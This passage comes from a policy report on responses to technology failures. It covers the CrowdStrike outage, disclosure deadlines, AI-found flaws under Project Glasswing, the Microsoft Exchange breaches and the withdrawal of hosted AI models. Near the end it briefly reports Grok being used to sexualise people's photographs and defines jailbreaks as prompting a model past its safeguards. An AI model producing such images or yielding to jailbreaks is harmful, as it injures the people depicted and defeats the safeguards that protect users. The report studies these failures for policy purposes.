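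The first US government alert, CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), came at 11:30 am Washington time on 19 July, ten hours after CrowdStrike withdrew the update. CISA confirmed that a faulty update, not an attack, had caused the outage, and referred customers to CrowdStrike for instructions. It also warned that criminals were already exploiting the outage with phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software. Over the following days CISA passed on new repair methods and warnings, including one about a malicious file aimed at CrowdStrike's customers in Latin America. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also published an alert, *Issue impacting CrowdStrike Falcon EDR* (2024), on 19 July.

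CISA later credited itself with speeding up repairs across the federal government in *JCDC’s Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). It said it had held online meetings with more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies, but did not estimate how much time this saved. The subcommittee's chairman said the outage had also reached computers at CISA, the Social Security Administration and the border agency, in a question quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

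In Britain, officials held two emergency meetings on the Friday through Cobra, the government's national crisis system. Prime Minister Keir Starmer received updates but did not convene a meeting (Reuters' *UK’s Starmer being kept updated on IT outage* (2024)). The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency, quickly established that nobody had attacked Britain's systems. An attack would have called for a different response, such as disconnecting networks and looking for intruders.

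The worst British disruption was in health care. Emis Web, the records system in more than half of family doctors' practices, stopped working, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024). Many practices lost access to appointments and test results. By Monday, NHS staff had applied the fixes and the doctors' systems were back online, according to a minister's statement to Parliament, *2024 Statement on CrowdStrike* (Reeves, 2024). Most other affected sectors had also largely recovered. This recovery was faster than CrowdStrike's figures might suggest, perhaps because organisations repaired their most important machines first.

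No government could have stopped the fault from spreading. The harm began as soon as CrowdStrike released the update, so *w* was zero in the warning-time formula. To act before the company did, an official with full legal power to order a withdrawal would have had to notice the crashes, find the cause and issue the order within 78 minutes. Only a safeguard already in place when the update went out could have prevented most of the damage.

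### Releasing updates in stages

The obvious safeguard was staged release, which CrowdStrike already used for its code. A company first sends an update to a small group of machines, often called a canary group, and monitors them for crashes. If they run normally, it sends the update to progressively larger groups, or rings. If they fail, it withdraws the update before the rest receive it.

If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty rule to 1% of the affected machines and noticed the crashes before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. At 15 minutes each, the repairs would have taken about 21,000 hours.

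Staged release works best on faults that appear quickly, as this one did. It would not have caught the original mismatch in February or March, when the first rules ran without trouble. A fault that slowly corrupts data, or appears only on a certain date, could pass through every stage unnoticed.

Releasing detection rules in stages also delays protection. The rules exist to catch new kinds of attack, so machines in the last ring are exposed to those attacks for longer, though they are safer from CrowdStrike's mistakes. CrowdStrike now lets customers receive rules early, at the general release or later, or refuse them altogether. Meyers told the hearing that the company cannot override these choices, even for an urgent threat.

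Faulty security updates had disabled Windows computers before 2024. Swalwell reminded the hearing that an update from another security company, Symantec, had crashed its customers' machines in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, adding an automatic rollback and moving code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, was chief technology officer of the antivirus company McAfee in 2010, when one of its updates deleted important Windows files and left computers unable to start.

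CrowdStrike's record only partly supports the strong form of the claim. The company fixed its release process quickly after its own failure, but had not done so after earlier failures at two other security companies. Meyers said that, as far as he knew, treating detection rules as carefully as code was still not standard in the industry.

### Who required the changes

CrowdStrike adopted staged release without an order from any government agency or court. It promised the change on 24 July and had put it in place by 6 August, together with new tests and more control for customers. It also hired two outside firms to review its code and release process, although it chose them itself.

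Political pressure may have contributed to CrowdStrike's changes. On 22 July, two days before the company announced its plans, the House committee asked Kurtz to testify. Meyers testified in his place on 24 September, after the main changes were complete. Congressional committees can question and embarrass a company, but they cannot order it to change its software. Swalwell asked whether the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated Log4j, should also investigate the outage. Meyers did not say whether it should, but promised that CrowdStrike would cooperate.

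Britain's government announced a review of lessons learned, but almost seven weeks later it was still describing the review as future work, according to PublicTechnology's *Microsoft outage* (2024). Reeves also told Parliament about a planned cyber security bill, but the government had announced it two days before the outage.

The best-known regulatory inquiry was into one of the outage's victims, Delta Air Lines, which took days longer to recover than its rivals. On 23 July the US Department of Transportation began investigating the airline's treatment of stranded passengers. The department had legal powers over airlines but none over a security company's updates. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court that October, claiming losses of about $500 million. CrowdStrike sued in return and blamed Delta for its slow recovery. CrowdStrike's standard contracts limit what customers can claim,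 so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to take care.

The outage also put pressure on Microsoft to change Windows. In September 2024, Microsoft met with security companies to discuss safer releases and ways for their products to do more outside the kernel. Meyers defended kernel access at the hearing, arguing that security programs need it to stop attackers from switching them off. When a congresswoman asked whether it was the only way, he replied that it was the industry standard. CrowdStrike had already accepted in August that more of the work could move out of the kernel as Windows came to support it.

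In November 2024 Microsoft announced Quick Machine Recovery, a feature that no regulator had required. It lets administrators send repairs over the internet to Windows computers that cannot start. During the July outage, technicians had to visit many such machines in person.

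## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and its deadlines

CrowdStrike's customers noticed its faulty update because their computers crashed within minutes. A vulnerability, however, usually causes no visible trouble until someone exploits it, so the maker may learn of it only if the person who finds it reports it. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which Alibaba's engineer followed with Log4j, is the industry's usual procedure for such reports.

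### From a private report to an installed patch

A finder can deal with the maker directly or ask a coordinator for help. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. A case handled by CERT/CC goes roughly like this:

1. The finder sends in a report. CERT/CC's staff try to verify it, and may decline the case if the flaw is minor or they are short of time.
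2. They pass the report to the maker and set a publication date, typically 45 days after they first try to make contact.
3. The maker develops and tests a patch. Where possible, it gives the patch privately to other companies that build its product into their own.
4. The maker or CERT/CC gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public list that lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same name.
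5. The maker and the finder comment on a draft announcement, usually one to two weeks before publication.
6. On the agreed date they publish the flaw and instructions for getting the patch. The National Vulnerability Database, which the US government runs, then adds an entry.
7. Owners install the patch.

The maker, finder and coordinator can speed up the first six steps, but only the machine's owner, or a maker that can update it remotely, can complete the last one.

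Coordinated disclosure is voluntary. If the maker never replies, CERT/CC warns the companies that use its product, sends the maker a reminder and publishes anyway. The finder can also publish at any time.

### 45 days or 90

CERT/CC, then funded by the US Defense Department, announced its 45-day rule in October 2000, as Menke (2000) reported in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*. A publicly funded body was setting deadlines for private software makers well over a decade before Google did.

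Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC thinks that large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet and that a shorter deadline would not help.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, gives makers 90 days to release a patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, if the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that owners have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes at once, unless the maker has promised one within the next 14 days, in which case the details come out by day 120. When attackers are already using a flaw, the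 maker gets seven days instead of 90.

Project Zero's extra 30 days matter more than the gap between its 90-day deadline and CERT/CC's 45-day one suggests. If a maker releases a patch on day 40, owners have 30 days to install it before publication under Project Zero's policy, but five under CERT/CC's standard timetable. In 2020, Project Zero also used a fixed date, publishing on day 90 however early the patch came. Willis (2021) announced the switch to the current policy.

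Other private finders have set their own deadlines. The security company VulnCheck allows 120 days with no extensions, but cuts this to seven days if attackers are using the flaw, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

### A deadline with no law behind it

Project Zero has no legal power over Apple, Microsoft or Samsung and can only publish what it knows. For more than a decade before the team existed, Google's researchers let makers choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and makers left some flaws unfixed, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a policy explanation that the team updated in July 2025. With a set deadline, a slow maker's customers will learn about the flaw and ask for a patch that does not exist. If a maker refuses to fix a flaw, the team publishes its report with an assessment of the refusal.

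Such a threat works only if the team carries it out. By 29 July 2025 it had published 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch. Google had extended the deadline in only ten cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors for which it gave the manufacturers 216 days.

Google (2015) reported that, of the first 154 vulnerabilities makers fixed, 85% were fixed within 90 days. In the decade from February 2015, Project Zero counted 1,927 vulnerabilities under its deadline. Makers fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch.

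It is harder to say how much of this improvement the deadline caused. Google Project Zero says one maker became 40% faster at fixing flaws in the same product over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But these are two selected companies, and software makers had other reasons to improve over the same period. The team also says some makers handle its reports before those without a deadline. If so, some of the gain came from making other finders wait longer.

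The main objection to deadlines is that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that an attacker usually has to combine several flaws, and that anyone skilled enough to do this from one of its reports could find another flaw without it. This is reasonable for most of what the team publishes, but it would be a poor answer for Log4Shell, which attackers could exploit with a single line of text. The team accepts that attackers look for published flaws that take little extra work. CERT/CC argues instead that researchers with no orderly way to publish often feel they must go public on their own to force makers to act.

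Project Zero's success partly supports the strong form of the claim, since a private team applied pressure that a regulator might otherwise have applied. But the pressure came from outside the companies responsible for the flaws, and Google funds it voluntarily. Lee Barney, a security consultant quoted in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, welcomed the team's work but argued that lasting change needs stronger government regulation.

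### How long makers take now

Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has published the dates of its vulnerability reports and of the fixes. By 3 November 2026, vendors had closed 57 of the reports it filed in 2026, nearly always with a fix. According to those dates, the median time from report to closure was 42 days, and vendors closed 54 of the 57 within 90 days.

Those figures overstate how fast makers fix flaws, because a flaw reported in September can appear among the closed cases only if somebody fixed it quickly. A fairer sample is the 46 reports the team filed by 5 August, all of which had reached their 90-day deadline by 3 November. Makers closed 37 of them (80%) in time, and the median time to close was about 70 days.

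Six reports were overdue, and five of those concerned Google's own Pixel phones and Android software. Google had received the oldest on 17 March, 231 days earlier. Dates from Google Project Zero show that in 2025 the company took about 200 days to fix three flaws in BigWave, a Pixel component. Project Zero can embarrass Google, its own employer, as it can other companies, but it evidently cannot make Google fix flaws quickly.

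A fix released on time may still not have reached anyone's device. When a graphics chip maker corrects its software, phone owners are protected only after the phone's maker includes the correction in an update. Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero now announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, naming the product and its maker but giving no technical details. Phone makers can then ask their suppliers about the flaw.

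Samsung fixed one such flaw on 7 October 2025, and the first phone known to have received the fix got it three weeks later. For 46 of the 57 closed reports from 2026, Project Zero lists the date the fix first reached a user's device as unknown.

### How long owners take, and how long attackers wait

Owners take a long time to install patches even when they are at obvious risk. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that owners fully repaired only about 54% of flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, which connect an organisation's network to the internet, over the year it covered. The median repair took 32 days, while the median time from a flaw's publication to mass attacks on it was zero days.

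VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2025 also show how little time owners have. Of 432 vulnerabilities with newly reported attacks, about a third had been attacked on or before the day their CVE entry appeared. A patch released that day comes too late for some victims, even if they install it immediately.

Both sets of figures cover flaws that attackers exploited, but most of the tens of thousands of flaws added to the CVE catalogue each year are never known to be exploited. An owner with 500 patches waiting therefore needs to know which few to install today.

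### What governments contribute

The CVE catalogue depends on a US government contract with MITRE, the American non-profit that runs it. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it for 11 months before it expired, so the service never stopped. Companies that assign their own CVE numbers could have continued for a while, but nobody had a tested replacement for the central service. In response, some board members announced a foundation that would make the catalogue less dependent on one government.

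CISA also helps owners choose which fixes to install first. Its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which set the first deadline for Log4Shell, generally gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to repair a newly listed flaw. Private firms can use the catalogue but don't have to meet its deadlines.

Bitsight, a company that scans the internet to rate organisations' security, studied the list's effect in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). Organisations took a median of 174 days to repair listed flaws and 621 days to repair others. Listing does not explain the whole difference, because listed flaws are also more dangerous and better known. Among organisations facing the same listed flaws, federal agencies, which had to obey CISA's deadlines, were 56% more likely than others to meet them. Agencies may differ from private firms in other ways, but this is the best evidence that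 a binding deadline gets fixes installed faster, which Project Zero's deadline cannot do directly.

China requires flaws to be reported to its industry ministry within two days, a rule Alibaba apparently broke over Log4j. The same regulations restrict publishing a flaw before the product's maker has a remedy, and forbid sharing an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation other than the maker. A Chinese researcher may therefore tell Apple about an iPhone flaw, but may not report it to an American coordinator like CERT/CC.

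The European Union requires less than China does. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report a flaw in their products once they know that attackers are using it. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Because attackers already know about every reported flaw, European officials hold fewer secrets than the Chinese ministry does, but the warnings come later.

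The European Commission proposed the act in September 2022, four years before the reporting duty began. If the duty counts as a response to Log4Shell, the rule time was four years and nine months.

### What happened when AI began finding the flaws

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Instead of releasing it to the public, the company gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By July they had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities, according to a company survey reported in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. These figures do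 not measure how many flaws the partners fixed.

Anthropic has published more about its own search of open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. These are the totals that Anthropic (2026) gave for all its Claude models on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
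| Reported to 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the projects' maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported to them. The number patched was 421 in early September, so they were patching roughly 100 a month. At that pace, the 4,458 unpatched reports would take more than three years to clear, even if Anthropic sent no more.

In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. That average covers only the 75 flaws patched by then, out of 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers, so it leaves out the slow cases, as does Project Zero's 42-day figure. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the system was overloaded. Some maintainers had asked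 Anthropic to report more slowly.

The harshest published assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which calls the results a "staggering failure" and counts only 217 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) leads with the same number. That count comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the company's own total of patches is 629. Both are small compared with 5,087. The lower number is probably too low, since VulnCheck's search found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, and an entry usually appears when a patch does.

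VulnCheck also treats more than 1,600 ledger entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic was withholding them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so most of those entries reflect poor sorting by the company. VulnCheck's September analysis gives better evidence for this worry, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

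Maintainers need time to check a report as well as to fix the flaw. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without that check, sometimes at their request. In October it launched an opt-in scanning service for open-source projects, which also leaves the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 reports from the service. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet judged the other nine. This is a small sample from one project, but each false report took up a volunteer's time.

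A deadline does little about this kind of delay. Project Zero's threat to publish worked on large companies because they had engineers they could move from other work, but embarrassment won't make a volunteer with 40 reports and a free evening work faster. Anthropic has nevertheless shortened its timetable. In May it said it followed the 90-day convention, but it now aims to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or after a patch. It also promises to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them, which will often conflict with the shorter deadlines.

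Companies that fix their own products have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. That fits the weak form of the claim, because these companies controlled the code they repaired.

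### The American clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which Pompilio (2026) described in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order created a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) lists the clearinghouse's three tasks: coordinating searches for flaws so that teams do not cover the same software, finding and checking flaws itself, and helping decide which ones to fix first and how to distribute the patches.

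The third task comes closest to the problem Glasswing exposed, but the order does not require developers to take part and rules out any licensing scheme for AI models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out. A clearinghouse can tell an overworked maintainer which ten of 40 reports to read first, but somebody still has to supply engineers or money to get those ten fixed sooner.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing on the same day. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

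### Whether faster finding helps

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Project Zero says that attackers study patches and quickly work out the details of the flaw even when the maker says nothing. Finding and patching a flaw can therefore leave people who are slow to update worse off, if attackers would never have found it themselves.

Let *r* be the chance that attackers build an attack from the patch, *u* the share of machines still unpatched when they use it, and *q* the chance that attackers would have found and used the flaw without the patch. On average, publishing the patch exposes a share *r* × *u* of the machines, and leaving the flaw hidden exposes a share *q*. Finding the flaw therefore reduces the danger only if *r* × *u* is smaller than *q*.

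Suppose attackers use one patch in 20, and 40% of machines are still unpatched when they do. The average exposure is 2%, so finding the flaw helps if attackers had more than a 2% chance of discovering it alone. If AI tools let them use half of all patches, the exposure rises to 20%. The same tools would also raise the chance that attackers discover the flaw alone, and nobody has good measurements of either the exposure or that chance. Faster installation helps in every case, because halving the share of unpatched machines halves the exposure.

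So far attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 credited to the company. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if maintainers were patching flaws before attackers learned of them. It could grow, since many of the flaws became public only recently and victims do not always notice an attack.

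The case for finding flaws quickly is strongest for software that updates itself, such as a browser, or that runs on its maker's own servers, because *u* soon falls close to zero. It is weakest for software like Log4j that is built into other products. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, attackers will have similar tools by mid-2027, long before maintainers at their autumn pace could fix the flaws Anthropic has already reported.

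## Two Microsoft breaches in which the US government did part of the response

Project Zero and CERT/CC can press a software maker to write a patch, but they cannot install it on other people's machines. In April 2021 the FBI deleted attackers' files from hundreds of privately owned American email servers without telling the owners first, though it did not patch the servers. In 2023 the State Department noticed spies in a Microsoft email service before Microsoft did.

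Both breaches involved Exchange, Microsoft's email software for organisations. Some customers run Exchange Server on their own computers and must install Microsoft's patches themselves. Others rent Exchange Online, which runs on Microsoft's computers, so the company can change it for everybody at once.

### Eight weeks from report to patch

On 5 January 2021 a researcher at DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security company, sent Microsoft a report on two vulnerabilities in Exchange Server, along with a working attack that combined them. The first let an attacker pose as the administrator without a password, and the second let the attacker write files to the server. Together they gave control of the server to anyone who could reach it over the internet. According to DEVCORE's *ProxyLogon* (2021), Microsoft confirmed the problem three days later and later planned a patch for 9 March.

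Attackers had found the same flaws. Volexity, an American security company, had seen attack traffic going back to 3 January and reported the flaws on 2 February, according to ITPro's *Microsoft was warned about Exchange Server flaws two months ago*. Microsoft released the patch on 2 March, a week earlier than planned but 56 days after DEVCORE's report and 28 days after Volexity's. That was slow by the standards of the private deadlines, since Project Zero's seven days for a flaw under attack and CERT/CC's usual 45 days would both have run out in February.

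Microsoft blamed the attacks on Hafnium, a group it linked to the Chinese state. Other groups joined in once the flaws were public, and attackers got into the email of at least 30,000 American organisations and 250,000 worldwide, according to SDxCentral (2021).

CISA issued an emergency directive on 3 March, one day after the patch. Its directive on Log4Shell that December took eight days. On 31 March CISA ordered federal agencies to use two tools written by Microsoft to check whether attackers had already got into their servers, according to CISA's *Remediating Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities*.

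Many owners were small organisations with no security staff, so on 15 March Microsoft released a one-click tool that applied a mitigation and scanned the server for known malicious files. A week later the company said that 92% of the Exchange servers it could see on the internet had either the patch or a mitigation. That was a quick improvement, but 8% were still open to attack. The figure also did not measure how many of the protected servers attackers had entered before their owners acted.

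### The FBI deletes the web shells

Many of the attackers had left behind a web shell, a small script that let them control the server remotely. Patching the server did not remove it. Owners cleaned thousands of machines, but at the end of March hundreds in the United States still had a web shell. Each remaining one had a different name and location, which made it harder to find.

The FBI asked a federal court in Texas for permission to remove the attackers' web shells, and the court allowed it to search for, copy and delete them. The Hill's *FBI launches operation to remove malware from computers in US* names the judge as Peter Bray. Agents sent a command through each web shell telling the server to delete only that file, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*. The department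 announced the operation on 13 April, six weeks after Microsoft's patch.

The operation removed only the web shells of one early hacking group. The FBI did not install any patches or look for other malicious software. Owners who had ignored the warnings since March therefore still had vulnerable servers, and an attacker could have installed a new web shell the next day. The operation was also small compared with the breach. Even if each of the few hundred servers belonged to a different organisation, they would represent at most about 3% of the 30,000 organisations affected.

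Critics objected mainly to the FBI's method. PubK Group, which covers government contracting, called the operation the first known of its kind carried out without the owners' prior knowledge, and Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group's Malicious Code* also treated it as new. PubK reported industry concern about the precedent. A court had let the FBI change files on computers whose owners were victims rather than suspects, and a later warrant might allow much more than deleting one file.

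The FBI tried to tell the owners afterwards, by email where it could find an address and otherwise through companies such as their internet providers. In its defence, a judge had approved the operation, and owners had already had six weeks of public warnings. The command also deleted only the web shell, which limited the FBI's interference but left the owners with most of the repair to do.

The FBI needed no new law for the operation because it could already ask a court for a warrant. It did so after most owners had acted, to help the rest.

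### The State Department's alarm

Exchange Online had a different weakness. When a user signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the email service checks before it opens a mailbox. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens.

By May 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft called Storm-0558 had one of these keys. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for personal accounts such as Outlook.com and had meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to a large outage, and it had no alarm to warn staff that a key was old. A programming error also made Exchange Online accept tokens signed with this key for work accounts, so the group could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox.

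The group was selective, reading mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, including the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, called Big Yellow Taxi. The rule relied on a log that recorded each time a program opened mail in a mailbox. The staff had spent three years learning which programs normally did this, so they could spot an unusual one. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent, but they investigated and called Microsoft that day. The earliest intrusion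 Microsoft found dates from 15 May, but it may have missed older ones because logs were usually kept for only 30 days.

Few if any of the other victims had this log, because Microsoft supplied it only with a more expensive licence. After the breach Microsoft turned on the log for the victims it had identified, but it could not supply records it had never collected. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the spies had taken its data on 21 June. Later records from Microsoft showed that they had first got in on 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also had trouble checking Microsoft's account of earlier activity because of the missing records.

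Better logs alone would not have been enough. The board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail, and that small ones would struggle to. The State Department had also paid people to write rules and follow up doubtful alerts.

### Eleven days to cut the spies off

Microsoft ran the service, so it should have been able to stop the intrusion quickly, but it did not know how the spies were getting in. It first assumed that they had stolen genuine tokens from infected devices and told the British agency so, and the agency spent two days collecting the victims' devices. Microsoft did not discover that the tokens were forged until 26 June.

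Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) gives the dates of the company's countermeasures. On 26 June Microsoft stopped the spies from renewing their tokens, and on 27 June it blocked tokens signed with the stolen key from opening work email. It finished replacing the key on 29 June, and on 3 July it blocked the old tokens for personal accounts. The board's timeline says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, but the board also says Microsoft discovered the key's role on 26 June, so the company's own dates are more plausible.

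Containment took 11 days for organisations and 17 for personal accounts because Microsoft first had to work out how the spies were getting in. This was far longer than CrowdStrike took to withdraw its faulty update. According to Microsoft's early account, the spies were still taking data from the Commerce Department five days after the State Department's call.

US agencies helped with the investigation. On 21 June the government used a legal demand to get a copy of the disk from a server that the spies had rented from an American hosting company. The disk gave investigators useful information about the attack, and analysis of the server later identified another compromised State Department account. CISA tried to reproduce the attack but could not forge a token without the key. Microsoft delayed contacting CISA until it was more certain of the facts, so CISA contacted Microsoft.

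Telling the victims also went badly. Microsoft warned them by text message and email, but some ignored the warnings as possible spam. Don Bacon, a Nebraska congressman, thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. He did not learn that spies had read his personal email until the FBI told him a month later. Microsoft lawfully gave the FBI a list of American accounts on 10 July, and the FBI eventually decided to contact every victim it could identify.

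### What the review board concluded

The Department of Homeland Security published the board's review on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The board, which had earlier investigated Log4Shell, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

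The board's main evidence was a series of mistakes by Microsoft. Avoiding any one of several of them would have stopped or limited the breach. If Microsoft had kept replacing old keys, the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023. If its software had rejected keys meant for personal accounts, the spies could not have opened government mailboxes. If it had checked for tokens that its systems had never issued, it would probably have noticed the intrusion itself. Google, Amazon and Oracle had safeguards of this kind, although the board learned this mainly from briefings by those companies, which all compete with Microsoft.

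Microsoft still did not know how the spies got the key. In September 2023 it had announced that they had probably taken it from a file saved when a computer crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that the file ever contained the key, and it told the board so in November. It did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft had thought the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would underestimate their own risk.

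The board made 25 nonbinding recommendations, mainly to Microsoft, other cloud companies and federal agencies. It wanted cloud companies to stop charging extra for security logs, which Microsoft had only recently stopped doing, and to tell the government about suspected attacks by foreign states even where no law required it. It also wanted Microsoft to consider delaying new features until its security was much better.

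### How far both responses depended on Microsoft

These breaches suggest that private companies cannot always handle the first response alone. In 2021 the FBI did a small part of a repair that hundreds of private owners had not made. In 2023 the State Department noticed an intrusion that Microsoft had missed. Without the department's call, the spies might have kept their access for much longer, since Microsoft's systems had raised no alarm in the first month.

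Defenders of the claim can reply that Microsoft did nearly all the containment in both cases. It wrote the 2021 patches and the tools that CISA told agencies to run. In 2023 only Microsoft could cancel the key and identify most of the victims. The FBI told the board that the company's help had been critical to understanding the attack. This is a good reply for the weak form of the claim, since only the company that controlled the service could cut the spies off. The exception is the web shells, which the FBI removed without needing Microsoft's help.

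The State Department was also acting as a customer when it noticed the intrusion. It had bought the better licence and employed skilled staff, and a large bank might have done the same. Its success is therefore weak evidence for giving governments more power over technology companies, and better evidence that customers need enough information to check on a company that runs a service for them. Customers of hosted AI models need this too, because if a model harms them, they may have only the records that the developer chooses to share.

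The strong form of the claim has less support. Existing powers were enough for the FBI's warrant and for the seizure of data from the spies' server. But no rule required Microsoft to provide the logs or correct its mistaken statement promptly, and the board thought that federal contracts might have to require cloud companies to report attacks. Companies' greater speed would not fill these gaps, because in each case Microsoft had a commercial or legal reason to hold back.

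### The board loses its members

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended the appointments of everyone on the department's advisory committees. In his memo, he gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Hacker News' *DHS Advisory Committee Memberships* (2025). The memo did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it removed all the board's members.

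The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into nine American telephone companies. A dismissed member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that the review was at an early stage and that the board had taken a few years to work out how to run investigations. Katie Moussouris, who had left the board in 2024, expected that any new members would have to start again.

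Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, called the decision "a massive gift to the Chinese spies" who had targeted Trump himself. Brian Harrell, a homeland security official in Trump's first term, replied that new administrations commonly make such changes, as Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported. This board, however, was created in 2022 and had never been through a change of president, and the dismissals interrupted an investigation, though Harrell may be right about advisory committees in general.

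In March 2025 the department announced that it would also close its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The department had told the dismissed advisers they could reapply, but no successor to the review board appears to have published a report on Salt Typhoon or any later breach.

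## Withdrawing a hosted AI model: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Grok in January 2026

Microsoft took 11 days to shut the spies out of Exchange Online because it first had to work out how they were getting in. A developer usually starts from an easier position when a hosted AI model misbehaves, because every request passes through computers the developer controls. It can change the model's behaviour without touching users' machines.

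In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, within five days of starting its release. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced a more serious problem. People on X, the social network it owns, were using its chatbot Grok to make sexualised versions of other people's photographs. xAI had much the same means of responding as OpenAI, but it imposed its first restriction about two weeks after the images began to spread, and only after regulators had intervened.

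### From a new instruction to a shutdown

A deployment correction is any step that limits a released AI model. The lightest is to change the system prompt, hidden text that the developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. The change takes effect with the next request, but the model's parameters stay the same, so it usually reduces a fault without removing it. Users can also find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to produce what its safeguards should block.

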